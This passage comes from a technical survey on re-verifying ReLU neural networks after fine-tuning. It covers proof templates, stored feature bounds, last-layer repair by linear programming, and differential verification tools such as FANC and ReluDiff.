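If such cases are rare coincidences, slightly randomizing the weights might make verification easy. This happens with some other problems. The simplex method for linear programming is slow on certain specially built examples, but fast on average once small random errors are added to them.

Soltanalian showed in July 2026 that this hope fails for exact verification of ReLU networks. In his model, an adversary chooses the network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise. The theorem uses a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, which is close to the largest single step in Wei and Liu's motion network. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network randomized in this way, fast randomized algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider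 very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have at most three inputs each.

The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true at once. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from those where at most 90% can be. Soltanalian sets the limit in the specification halfway between the two cases, so the largest output is at least m/60 from it in either case. The effect of the noise on the output also grows in proportion to m, but it is very likely to stay below m/60, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). The randomized network is therefore as hard to verify as the original.

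The theorem concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and does not predict how long verification takes for networks trained on real data. It also does not rule out fast methods for special cases, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs or few unstable neurons. It applies to a verifier that receives only the randomized network, with no earlier proof. In Soltanalian's construction, an earlier proof would help a great deal. Someone who had already proved the original network safe with a margin of m/60 could add up the largest possible effect of each weight change, and in nearly every case the total would be smaller than the margin.

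## Reusing bounds stored at intermediate layers

A verifier that reuses old case splits still has to bound every leaf from the input to the output. If it also stores its bounds at an intermediate layer, it can sometimes skip the layers before or after that layer, depending on which weights changed.

### Changes on either side of a stored layer

Suppose the verifier has stored an enclosure of the values at layer k. If an update changes only layers after k, the enclosure is still correct, so the verifier can start from it and bound only the later layers. The extreme case is fine-tuning only the last layer. This is one way to reuse earlier results in what Wei and Liu call incremental computation.

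In the two-neuron network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x), the stored ranges of the hidden neurons on the branch [0, 1] are [1, 2] and [0, 1]. If both output weights rise to 2.1, these ranges give an upper bound of 6.3 on the output. A verifier that instead stored the hidden neurons as the expressions x + 1 and 1 − x would compute the output as exactly 4.2.

If an update changes only layers up to k, the stored enclosure at layer k may be wrong, but the part of the old proof that covers the later layers still holds. That part showed that the later layers map every value in a certain set at layer k, called a template, to a permitted output. The verifier computes the new enclosure at layer k and checks whether it fits inside the template. If it does, the specification holds and the verifier can skip the later layers. When both sets are boxes, the check only compares their lower bounds and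 their upper bounds for each neuron.

If layers on both sides of the template change, the verifier has to prove the template again on the new later layers before using it. This saves no computation for a single input set, because running the template through the later layers takes about as long as running the new enclosure through them. The template is also larger, so its proof is more likely to fail. Re-proving it is worthwhile when many input sets fit inside it, since one pass through the later layers then replaces many.

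### Widening a template

The enclosure from the old proof can serve as a template, but if any neuron's range grew even slightly, the new enclosure would no longer fit inside it. The verifier therefore widens the set, checks the later layers again, and repeats this as long as the proof succeeds. A binary search can find roughly how far the set can be widened.

On the branch [0, 1], the two-neuron network meets its output limit of 7 as long as the upper bounds on the hidden neurons add up to at most 3.5. These bounds are originally 2 and 1, so raising each by 0.25 gives a template with upper limits of 2.25 and 1.25. The lower bounds can drop to zero, because smaller hidden values only reduce the output. If every weight and bias in the first layer can move by up to δ, the new upper bounds are 2 + 2δ and 1 + δ, which stay within the template for δ up to 0.125.

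Multiplying both upper bounds by 7/6 works better. They become about 2.33 and 1.17, which also add up to 3.5, but the new bounds fit for δ up to 1/6. A good template leaves the most room where the update moves the values most.

Both templates use the whole margin, so any increase in both output weights invalidates them. Multiplying by 13/12 instead leaves some margin. The resulting template allows first-layer changes of up to 1/12 and output weights of up to about 2.15.

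### FANC: moving templates to a changed network

*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates to answer many questions about one unchanged network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks whose weights have changed. Their tool, FANC, checks whether an image keeps its label under many small attacks, such as replacing any 2×2 patch of pixels. A digit image has 729 such patches, and each one gives a separate input set, or query.

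FANC first divides the image into larger squares. For each square, it searches for a large ε such that the original network provably assigns the same label when the pixels in that square change by up to ε. It then bounds the values these altered images can produce at layer k and stores a box containing them as a template.

When the weights change, FANC runs the unaltered image through the first k layers of the new network and stretches each template to include a small box around the result. This takes little computation because it follows a single point instead of a set. FANC then tries to prove each stretched template on the new network's later layers and discards those that fail. Finally, it bounds each query up to layer k and checks whether a remaining template contains it. Queries that fit no template continue to the output as usual, so FANC proves at least as much as the verifier it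 is built on.

Stretching the templates raised the overall speed-up from 1.26× to 1.5×. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic also found that an ε slightly below the maximum often gave templates that worked on more networks, which makes sense because those templates leave some margin for changes in the later layers.

The median speed-up was 1.55× after quantization and 1.48× after pruning, with a maximum of 4.1×. The quantization figures exclude the time spent building templates. When the total includes that time and the time to verify both the original network and one quantized version, the speed-up ranged from 0.99× to 2.35×. The weakest results came from a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier rounded to 8 bits, for which only 28% of the templates could be proved again.

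To predict whether templates will work, the FANC paper measures how far the new network's values differ from the old ones, relative to the size of the old values. It takes the largest difference at any layer over a set of images. For a fully connected digit classifier, pruning gave these results:

| Weights pruned | Largest relative difference | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.80× |
| 30% | 0.027 | 2.75× |
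| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78× |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09× |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.97× |

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic describe the speed-up as inversely proportional to this difference, but here it hardly changes up to a difference of 0.10 and then falls sharply. A convolutional digit classifier still had a speed-up of 1.48× at 0.16, so the point where the speed-up falls has to be found for each network. Ugare et al. did not test individual gradient steps, which would usually change a network much less than removing 70% of its weights.

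### Checking the layers separately

With only one input set, stored bounds can still save time by letting the verifier check different parts of the network in parallel. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) stores a set, called a state abstraction, for every layer. In the old proof, each layer maps its stored set into the next one, and the last set lies inside the permitted outputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks whether each updated layer still maps its stored set into the next. If they all do, the specification holds. No check depends on the result of another, so they can all run at once.

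The checks need some slack in the stored sets. If interval arithmetic produced those sets one layer at a time, there is none, because interval arithmetic is exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. Any increase in a neuron's maximum then makes its layer fail. Checking two or more layers together usually leaves more room. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

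n₄ = ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12, but the true maximum is 6. If fine-tuning raises the two weights of 2 to 2.5, the interval bound rises to 15 and no longer fits within the stored bound, while the true maximum rises only to 7.5. An exact solver applied to these two layers would therefore accept the update. In a six-layer network, keeping the sets at layers 2 and 4 gives three problems of two layers each. Larger groups of layers leave more slack but are harder to solve exactly.

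If one layer fails its check, the verifier can compute a larger set for that layer and propagate it through the following layers until the result fits inside a stored set. The old proof then covers the remaining layers, provided they passed their own checks. In the worst case, the result never fits and the whole network needs a new proof.

Cheng and Yan propose two other kinds of reuse. The first reuses a network abstraction, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the simpler network is safe and its outputs also include all those of the fine-tuned network, the fine-tuned network is safe too. The second reuses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the outputs extend at most 2 beyond their old range. This argument covers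 new inputs to an unchanged network. The old constant may not hold after fine-tuning, so it alone cannot prove that the fine-tuned network is safe.

They tested the stored sets on a one-tenth-scale car that steered by camera. Re-verifying four successively fine-tuned networks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original time. The first figure is high because the original proof was already fast. These times count only the slowest part, assuming that all parts run in parallel. The paper also reports a figure of 0.16%, but that is for a larger input set with the weights unchanged.

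The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutions, which stayed frozen during fine-tuning. Their input set came from the feature values recorded on the training images, plus a margin. A new image could produce features outside that set, so the car also needed a monitor to detect when the proofs did not apply.

Retraining can also be designed to keep the stored bounds valid. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) attaches a certificate for each proved property to the network and adds retraining steps meant to preserve the certificate. The method kept all the proved properties on the models tested across four datasets, while ordinary continual learning often lost some.

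### When templates slow verification down

Computing and checking templates takes time, which is wasted if few queries fit inside them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They used networks with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons, covering six training methods on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 100 images per network, they generated queries such as 1,000 random choices of up to 30 pixels that an attacker could change freely. They measured how many queries fit inside one template at each layer.

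They explain the results with a measure called jointly stable neurons, which is the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. If a neuron is unstable in a query, meaning that its pre-activation can be positive or negative, it must also be unstable in any template that contains the query. A template for many queries therefore has the unstable neurons of all of them, and each unstable neuron adds over-approximation in the later layers.

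For example, suppose ten queries each have five unstable neurons in a layer of 200. If the same five are unstable every time, 97.5% of the neurons are stable in all ten queries. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, only 75% are. A template containing all ten queries then has at least 50 unstable neurons, so its proof is much more likely to fail.

More queries usually fit within the stored bounds at later layers, where different versions of an image produce more similar values. A larger share of queries generally fit in networks trained with the four methods designed for provable robustness than in those trained normally or on attacked images. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, few queries fit even though many neurons were jointly stable, probably because the neurons' ranges differed too much between queries.

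Matching at a later layer leaves less work to skip. Das and colleagues express this trade-off as

speed-up = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here m templates at layer k of an L-layer network are used for r queries, and ρ is the fraction of those queries that fit a template. Building one template takes λ times as long as verifying one query from scratch, comparing a query with one template takes time η, and bounding one layer takes time ν. The two middle terms are the overhead.

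For a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2, a 60% match rate and 10% total overhead, the speed-up is 1/(1 + 0.1 − 0.6 × 5/7), or about 1.49×. At least 14% of queries have to match to break even. With the template at layer 6 and the same match rate and overhead, verification is slightly slower than without a template.

Earlier tools used template layers chosen by hand. Das and colleagues tested a fixed policy of one template at each of layers 2 and 3, and it slowed verification of some networks by as much as 14%. On one digit classifier, only 0.5% of the queries matched a template, and verification ran at 0.91 times its normal speed.

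Their own tool, FastCert, does a trial run of 200 sample queries per image before verification starts, to compare different layers and numbers of templates. It turns templates off if no layer is likely to save more time than the templates take. On the same digit classifier, it found layers where 89% of the queries matched, giving a speed-up of 1.17×. Over 48 combinations of network, verifier and query generator, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. Where templates could not help, the trial run still slowed verification by an average of 1.6%, while the fixed policy slowed it by 10.1%.

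### Templates and repeated weight updates

The weights never change in this study, and the time spent on each image's templates is spread over up to 75,000 queries. After an update to the later layers, every template needs a new proof, which takes (L − k)/L of the time for a full verification. Each match saves the same amount of time. Therefore, even if comparing boxes takes no time, reuse helps only if matched queries outnumber templates.

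Re-proving a template cannot help when a controller has one specification and one input set, because each update then requires only one query. Ordinary local robustness has the same problem because there is only one query per image. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic report that FANC did not speed up verification of local robustness.

Splitting a proof into branches creates more queries, but the queries may not all fit in one template. In the two-neuron network, any box that contains the hidden values from both branches includes the point where both neurons equal 2. The output there is 8, which violates the specification.

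The idea behind jointly stable neurons carries over to weight updates. A template that covers several versions of a network must include the unstable neurons of every version, so it becomes harder to prove as the versions diverge. Das and colleagues did not measure how quickly the difficulty grows during training.

Templates are most useful for a single query when an update changes only early layers, because the templates then need no new proof. In a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2, a match saves about five sevenths of the work in this case. However, fine-tuning more often freezes the early layers and changes the late ones. If only the last two of the seven layers change, the verifier can save the same amount without a template by starting from the enclosure stored at layer 5.

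## Fine-tuning only the last layer

If updates change only the last layer, a verifier can bound the outputs of the frozen layers once and reuse those bounds after each update. It then only has to bound a single linear map, which is far easier than bounding the whole network.

### Why engineers adapt only the last layer

The frozen layers turn the raw input into features, and the last layer combines these features into an output. Learning good features takes a lot of data, but recombining them for a new user or setting often takes very little.

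*Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) fine-tunes only the last layer of a network for a robot that assembles computers alongside a person. The network predicts the next three positions of the person's wrist from the previous three. Because people move differently, the network keeps adapting, but only the 369 parameters in its last layer change. One adaptation took 0.031 seconds, compared with 0.375 seconds for a method that adapts every layer by gradient descent. The camera delivered a new position about every 0.05 seconds, so only the last-layer method could keep up.

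Adapting only the last layer was also more accurate than adapting every layer. On the wrist recordings, its mean squared error was 12.0 cm², against 27.3 cm² for adapting every layer. Much of that gap existed before either network adapted, when the errors were 16.4 and 29.7. The benefit of adaptation is clearer on a public dataset of walking, running and jumping, where last-layer adaptation cut the error from 30.3 to 5.6, while adapting every layer cut it from 27.5 to 21.9. *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020) uses the same design, and Wei and Liu based their motion-prediction test on this work.

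Cheng and colleagues update the last layer by recursive least squares, which refits it to recent data. This method has no fixed learning rate and starts with a very large gain, so early steps can be big. The step limits for gradient descent and Adam don't apply to it.

Last-layer retraining of classifiers can change the weights even more. A network trained on photographs of birds may learn to rely on the background, because most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. Its features usually describe both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Engineers can replace that layer with a new one trained on held-out data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on the image network ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, and found that it helps the groups the network classifies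 least accurately mainly when the held-out data represent the groups more evenly than the original training data did. Since the new layer is trained from scratch, its weights may end up too far from the old ones for a proof that tolerates only small changes to be of much use.

Adapting the last layer works only if the frozen features suit the new task. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024), He, Choudhary and Shi adapted every layer of a network that helps a small drone follow a path in strong wind. Their controller outperformed a range of older ones by 19% to 39%. In *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation* (2026), last-layer adaptation beat two meta-trained alternatives on a drone task that the pretrained network already handled well. When the goal moved outside the training region, methods that also changed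 earlier layers had the lowest errors. Last-layer updates are easy to verify, but they are least adequate for large changes in conditions.

### Storing the features

Before deployment, the verifier splits the problem into branches as usual. For each branch, it computes and stores an enclosure of the values at the last frozen layer. After an update, it applies the new last layer to every stored enclosure and checks whether the result lies inside the permitted outputs. If every branch passes, the specification holds for the new network, because every input belongs to some branch and the update does not change the input's values at the last frozen layer.

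This works whether the verifier split the inputs or the neurons, because with the early layers frozen, each input stays in the same branch.

If a branch fails, the new last layer may still be safe, because the stored enclosure may be too loose. The verifier can split that branch further and replace the stored enclosure with the tighter ones. These remain valid for every later update to the last layer, so it can be worth running a verifier for days before deployment.

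The enclosures take little memory to store if they are boxes. Wei and Liu's motion network has 100 features and 250 branches, so a lower and an upper bound for each feature in each branch come to 50,000 numbers. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is still not many, but for a network of that size it is hard to compute an enclosure tight enough to prove anything.

### Checking a new last layer

Let h be the vector of features, so that the output is y = Wh + b. A typical requirement has the form c·y ≤ d, where c again holds one coefficient per output. Substituting for y gives

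a·h + c·b ≤ d, where a = Wᵀc

The vector a has one coefficient per feature. The verifier needs the largest value that a·h can take over the stored set.

For a box with center m and half-widths r, this is

a·m + |a₁|r₁ + |a₂|r₂ + …

For a zonotope with center m and direction vectors g₁, g₂, …, it is

a·m + |a·g₁| + |a·g₂| + …

The maximum occurs when each vector's coefficient is at the end of its range that makes its term positive. Both formulas are exact for the stored set, so any over-approximation comes from the frozen layers.

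Combining c with W before computing any bounds is better than bounding each output separately. Suppose class 1 scores h and class 2 scores h − 1, where h lies between 0 and 5. The separate ranges, [0, 5] and [−1, 4], overlap, so they don't show which class wins. Subtracting one score from the other first cancels h and shows that class 1 is always ahead by exactly 1.

For the motion network, checking 250 boxes takes about half a million multiplications, which a laptop can do in roughly a millisecond. Checking a zonotope takes longer than checking a box because a zonotope may have hundreds of direction vectors.

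### Why the safe last layers form a convex set

For a fixed feature vector h, the requirement a·h + c·b ≤ d is a linear inequality in the weights and biases of the last layer. A last layer is safe if it satisfies the corresponding inequality for every feature vector the frozen layers can produce and every requirement in the specification. Any set defined by linear inequalities, even infinitely many, is convex, which means it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

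We can also check this directly. Suppose the last layers (W, b) and (W′, b′) are both safe. For any h, the average of the two layers gives

½(W + W′)h + ½(b + b′) = ½(Wh + b) + ½(W′h + b′)

The right side is the average of two permitted outputs. Both satisfy c·y ≤ d, so any weighted average of them does too. An engineer who has safe last layers for two drivers can therefore blend them in any proportion without running a verifier.

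The argument requires the permitted outputs to form a convex set, which they don't always do. Suppose a network scores the options left, straight and right, and must never choose straight. For some input, one version of the last layer gives the scores (3, 2, 0) and another gives (0, 2, 3). Both are safe, but their average gives (1.5, 2, 1.5), so the network chooses straight.

When two layers change, the average of two safe networks can be unsafe. For example, if the output of the network v·ReLU(ux) at x = 1 must be at most 5, the network is safe with u = 4 and v = 1, and also with u = 1 and v = 4, because both give an output of 4. Averaging the weights gives u = v = 2.5 and an output of 6.25, which is over the limit.

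The safe set for the last layer does not depend on the current weights, so a program can compute it before the first update. For ReLU networks, a finite list of inequalities describes this set. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, divide the input set into regions where the network is linear. Within a region, the output is highest at a corner, so they check only the corners, which they call key points. They can find the regions quickly for large networks if the inputs vary along a line, and for medium-sized networks if the inputs vary over a plane. In general, the number of regions can grow exponentially, so last-layer updates remain hard to verify in the worst case. For most input sets, the verifier has to use enclosures instead, which give a smaller but still convex set of last layers.

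### How the shape of the stored set limits the weights

Let the two-neuron network have output weights w₁ and w₂:

f(x) = w₁·ReLU(x + 1) + w₂·ReLU(1 − x), for x in [−1, 1]

The output must again be at most 7. As x goes from −1 to 1, the features move along the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The output is highest at one of the two ends, so the exact conditions are 2w₂ ≤ 7 and 2w₁ ≤ 7. Each weight can therefore be as large as 3.5, regardless of the other.

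A zonotope represents this segment exactly, with center (1, 1) and the single direction (1, −1). The formula gives w₁ + w₂ + |w₁ − w₂|, which is twice the larger weight, so the conditions are the same.

A box bounds each feature separately, so it loses the connection between the two features. If we split the inputs at x = 0, the features lie in [1, 2] × [0, 1] on one branch and [0, 1] × [1, 2] on the other. For nonnegative weights, these boxes require 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 7 and w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 7.

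| Stored set | Conditions on nonnegative weights | Largest equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 2w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 7 | 1.75 |
| Two boxes | 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 7 and w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 7 | 2.33 |
| Four boxes | 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≤ 7, 1.5w₁ + w₂ ≤ 7 and their mirror images | 2.8 |
| Exact segment | w₁ ≤ 3.5 and w₂ ≤ 3.5 | 3.5 |

Two boxes certify two thirds of the nonnegative weight pairs that are truly safe, measured by area.

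The inequalities also permit some changes that a limit on size alone would rule out. The theorem of Ugare and colleagues allowed the output weights to move by 0.447 from (2, 2), which is the distance from that point to the nearest boundary of the two-box region. The pair (3, 0.5) is 1.8 away from (2, 2) and still satisfies both inequalities. A single distance limit must be small enough to be safe in the worst direction, even though the inequalities allow larger changes in other directions.

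A zonotope can give a wider range for a single feature than a box computed with interval arithmetic, because each unstable ReLU adds over-approximation to the zonotope. If both enclosures are sound, the verifier can store both and use whichever gives the tighter bound on the output.

### Measured times

Wei and Liu repeated their motion-prediction test with updates to the last layer only, at the same learning rate as before.

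| Method | Time per step | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verify from scratch | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| Reuse the branches | 3.94 s | 93.69% |
| Reuse the branches and store features | 0.47 s | 93.69% |
| Reuse the branches and use interval weights | 0.38 s | 93.67% |
| All three | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

Storing the features made re-verification about eight times faster than reusing only the branches. Coverage stayed the same, because storing the features only avoids repeating a calculation that would have given the same result. The proofs are again partial.

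Interval weights take less time per step on average, but a step that rebuilds the ranges still takes about 3.9 seconds. With stored features, every step takes about half a second, which is better for a system that has to meet a deadline.

Combining the two methods also makes the rebuilds faster. The averages are consistent with the verifier rebuilding the ranges about once every 14 steps and spending 0.09 seconds per step on other work. If so, most of the remaining 0.12 seconds has little to do with bounding the network.

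Even 0.12 seconds is too slow for a camera that delivers a position every 0.05 seconds. Wei and Liu's program took almost 2 milliseconds per branch with stored features, far longer than the arithmetic for a box takes, so it was probably handling more complicated sets. A program that checked only boxes could easily finish within 0.05 seconds, though it might verify less of the input set.

### When the stored features stop being valid

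Wei and Liu's algorithm uses the stored features only if the input set is the same as at the previous step. It could also use them if the input set had shrunk, since a smaller set can't produce new features. If the set grows or moves, the affected branches need new enclosures. The stored features therefore can't be reused to check robustness around each new frame of a video, because every frame defines a new input set. The specification's output limits can change freely, since the frozen layers don't depend on them.

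Features can change even when the weights that compute them are frozen. Many image networks, including ResNet-50, use batch normalization, which subtracts a running mean from each value and divides by a running standard deviation. In common training software, these statistics keep updating in training mode even if the weights are frozen. Suppose the two-neuron network divided its features by a running standard deviation that fell from 1 to 0.8. The feature vector (2, 0) would become (2.5, 0), and an output weight of 3.5, previously safe, would give 8.75 instead of 7. Engineers should hold these statistics constant during fine-tuning and confirm after each update that nothing before the last layer has changed. BERT avoids this problem because its normalization uses only the current input.

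Adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network such as low-rank updates, cause a similar problem because they leave the original weights untouched. An adapter in an early layer changes the features, but comparing the original weights won't reveal the change. The verifier can still reuse an enclosure stored for a layer before the first adapter, though it has to bound everything after that layer again.

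Some verifiers never compute a set of features to store. Linear relaxation usually works backward from the output, so it starts with the last layer's weights. When those change, the verifier can keep the bounds on each hidden neuron and the slopes λ it has tuned, but it has to repeat the backward pass through every layer. To use the shortcut, an engineer must make the verifier bound the features themselves.

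Reusing hidden bounds is more dangerous when the verifier has tightened them by considering only inputs that might violate the specification. In the two-neuron network with both output weights at 2, each feature lies between 0 and 2. An output above 7 would require both features to exceed 1.5, so the verifier can narrow their ranges to [1.5, 2] while it looks for a violation. If the output weights then change to 4 and −1, the narrowed ranges give an output of at most 4·2 − 1.5 = 6.5, which is below the limit of 7. However, at x = 1 the features are (2, 0) and the output is 8. Reusing the narrowed ranges would produce a false proof because they were valid only for the old last layer.

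### Repairing a last layer that fails

If an update violates the specification and only the last layer can change, linear programming can find the smallest repair.

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) starts from a list of inputs that the network gets wrong. The method runs each input through the frozen layers to get its features, which turns the desired outcome into linear inequalities on the last layer's weights. A linear program then finds the smallest M for which the inequalities can be satisfied without moving any weight by more than M. In the paper's example, an input has features (0, 2) and the two classes score −2 and 2. To make the scores equal, the program raises one weight by 1 and lowers another by 1, so M = 1.

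The same idea can enforce a specification over a whole input set if the inequalities come from stored features. A looser enclosure of those features makes the repair larger than necessary. Suppose the two-neuron network's output weights have drifted to (4, 2), which gives an output of 8 at x = 1. With the exact segment, the smallest repair lowers the first weight by 0.5. With two boxes, it lowers both weights by 1, to (3, 1).

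Even a small change to the weights can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on other inputs. Goldberger and colleagues tested this by removing watermarks, which are inputs with deliberately odd labels that let a vendor recognize its network. Removing a watermark is mathematically the same task as correcting a wrong label. Their digit classifier had 1,500 weights in its last layer and was 97% accurate. When they minimized the largest change to any weight, removing one watermark required a largest change of 0.34 on average, and accuracy fell to 87%. When they instead minimized the sum of all the changes, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. Removing 25 watermarks at once while minimizing the largest change left an average accuracy below 10%.

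A repair needs inequalities for any other behavior it must protect. Because the safe set is convex, a linear program can correct the listed inputs and enforce a specification at the same time. If no last layer gives every listed input its required output, solving the program proves this by showing that the inequalities contradict one another. When the inequalities come from enclosures, a contradiction may only mean that the enclosures are too loose.

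Goldberger and colleagues also tried to make an ACAS Xu network satisfy a property it had violated. They corrected one counterexample, ran a verifier to find the next, added it to the list of counterexamples to correct, and repeated. Each repair changed only one or two weights, by at most about 0.003. They stopped the program after several days, while it was checking the third repair. Current verifiers would probably finish each check much sooner, but the loop still might not end. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests the fault was not confined to a small part of the input set.

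### Repair in earlier layers

The last layer may have too few weights to satisfy every requirement. In a two-class model with 768 features, only the difference between the two scores matters, so there are effectively 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and a bias). With more than 769 examples to correct or preserve, there may be no solution. By comparison, a 768×768 layer just before the last one has about 590,000 weights.

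Repairing an earlier layer is harder because changing its weights can switch neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repaired copy computes the values. If the repair changes only one layer, the output is linear in that layer's weights, so linear programming works for any layer, and the safe weights for that layer form a convex set. The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, so a verifier needs to support the two-copy structure, and running it takes about twice as much computation.

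*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the layer before the last in language classifiers. It approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, solves for the smallest change that meets the requirements, and repeats from the new weights. Because the approximation is inexact, it then checks the results on the real network. In the reported tests, every example listed for repair ended up with the right label, and every example meant to be preserved kept its label. The method also gives each repaired example a radius within which its label can't change, but this radius applies to the vector entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't directly show which changes of wording are safe.

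Solving for exact repairs becomes slow in larger models. *RepTran* (2026) compares several methods on the same part of a vision transformer's final block. One variant of PRoViT, an earlier method that uses linear programming, ran out of time on five of nine benchmarks. RepTran's search was faster but doesn't guarantee that the repair works on new inputs.

Repair can also restore a proof about a system that a network controls. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in every starting state. It also satisfies a condition that prevents it from becoming positive as the system moves, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. If the certificate is itself a neural network and only its last layer changes, all these conditions are linear in that layer's weights.

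*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to repair such certificates when a new obstacle appears. The method leaves the old certificate unchanged except near the obstacle, where it reuses the certificate's learned structure. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller there, and as a last resort it retrains locally. The method succeeded in every test, usually within tens of seconds, while retraining from scratch failed in most. Where retraining succeeded, repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Tens of seconds is fast enough for a mining robot that occasionally finds a new obstacle in its path, but too slow for a network that updates several times a second.

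## Bounding the difference between the old network and the new one

When an update changes early and late layers together, stored features and templates save little work. The old proof can still help if the two networks' outputs differ by no more than the proof's margin on every input in the set. The verifier proves this bound instead of proving the specification again.

### The transfer argument

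Let f be the old network and f′ the new one, and suppose the specification requires an output of at most d. If the old proof has a margin of m, then f(x) ≤ d − m for every x in X. If also f′(x) − f(x) ≤ m for every x in X, adding the two inequalities gives f′(x) ≤ d, so the new network meets the specification too.

Suppose an update raises both output weights of the two-neuron network from 2 to 2.2. On the branch [0, 1], the hidden values are at most 2 and 1, so the output rises by at most 0.2·2 + 0.2·1 = 0.6. The same bound holds on the other branch. The two-branch proof had a margin of 1, so the new network still satisfies the property.

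This example saves nothing, because bounding the new network directly on the same branches gives 6.6, which is also below 7. The argument is more useful when the old proof was tight and took a lot of computation, because a crude bound on the small difference can then be enough even if a crude bound on the whole new output is not. Linear relaxation showed that the original output is exactly 4, a margin of 3. Without any split, intervals show that the update adds at most 0.2·2 + 0.2·2 = 0.8, so the new output is at most 4.8. Bounding the new network directly with intervals on the same unsplit range would give 8.8, which is above 7.

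A classifier's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If each score can change by up to ε, the old network's margin must be more than 2ε to guarantee that the new network still picks the correct class.

After several updates, the verifier should compare the current network with the one it originally verified. Suppose one update raises the output weights from 2 to 2.2 and the next returns them to 2. Adding the two differences gives 1.2, which exceeds the margin of 1, even though the current network is identical to the original.

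### Closeness is not safety

Proving that the new network is close to the old one does not prove that it meets a specification. If the old network's output reaches 7.1 when the limit is 7, a new network that stays within 0.01 of it is also unsafe. The ACAS Xu network that Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair had a fault of this kind, and a close copy would have had it too.

A new network can also differ greatly from the old one and still be safe. If both output weights fall from 2 to 1, the output drops from 4 to 2. A test that allows a change of at most 1 in either direction would reject this update, even though it moves the output further from the limit. The transfer argument requires a bound only on changes toward the limit, but most tools for comparing networks bound changes in both directions.

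Closeness between the old and new networks is most useful as a goal in itself when nobody can write down exactly what the network should do. Teuber, Kern and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that it is comparatively easy to state that a new network should behave like a trusted old one. This goal suits compression better than online adaptation, which is meant to change behavior.

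### Following the difference through the layers

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges gives a loose bound on the difference. On the branch [0, 1], the old output lies in [2, 6] and the new one in [2.2, 6.6], so subtraction puts the difference between −3.8 and 4.6, while the true difference is 0.4 for every input. The upper bound of 4.6 pairs the old network's lowest output with the new network's highest, which would require two different inputs.

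Differential verification avoids this by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounding the difference between them, one layer at a time. For a linear step,

new difference = W′ × (difference entering the layer) + (W′ − W) × (old values entering the layer)

plus any change in the biases. This is the same split that gave the layer-by-layer bound with norms, but here every neuron keeps its own range or linear expression. Differences with opposite signs can then cancel.

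If a neuron is on in both networks, its ReLU leaves the difference unchanged, and if it is off in both, the difference becomes zero. If the neuron can switch in either network, the difference may shrink, but it can't grow or change sign.

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested this approach by comparing a network with an exact copy of itself. They merged the two into a single network that output the difference between their results, and gave it to two ordinary verifiers. One ran out of time after several hours, and the other could not prove that the difference was near zero however long it ran. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved it in under a second. All the weight differences are zero, so the difference it computes stays zero in every layer.

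### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff keeps the difference as a linear expression in the inputs where it can, but often has to replace it with a plain interval when a neuron is unstable. If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input set along the input that seems to affect the difference most, which may not be the one that affects the output most.

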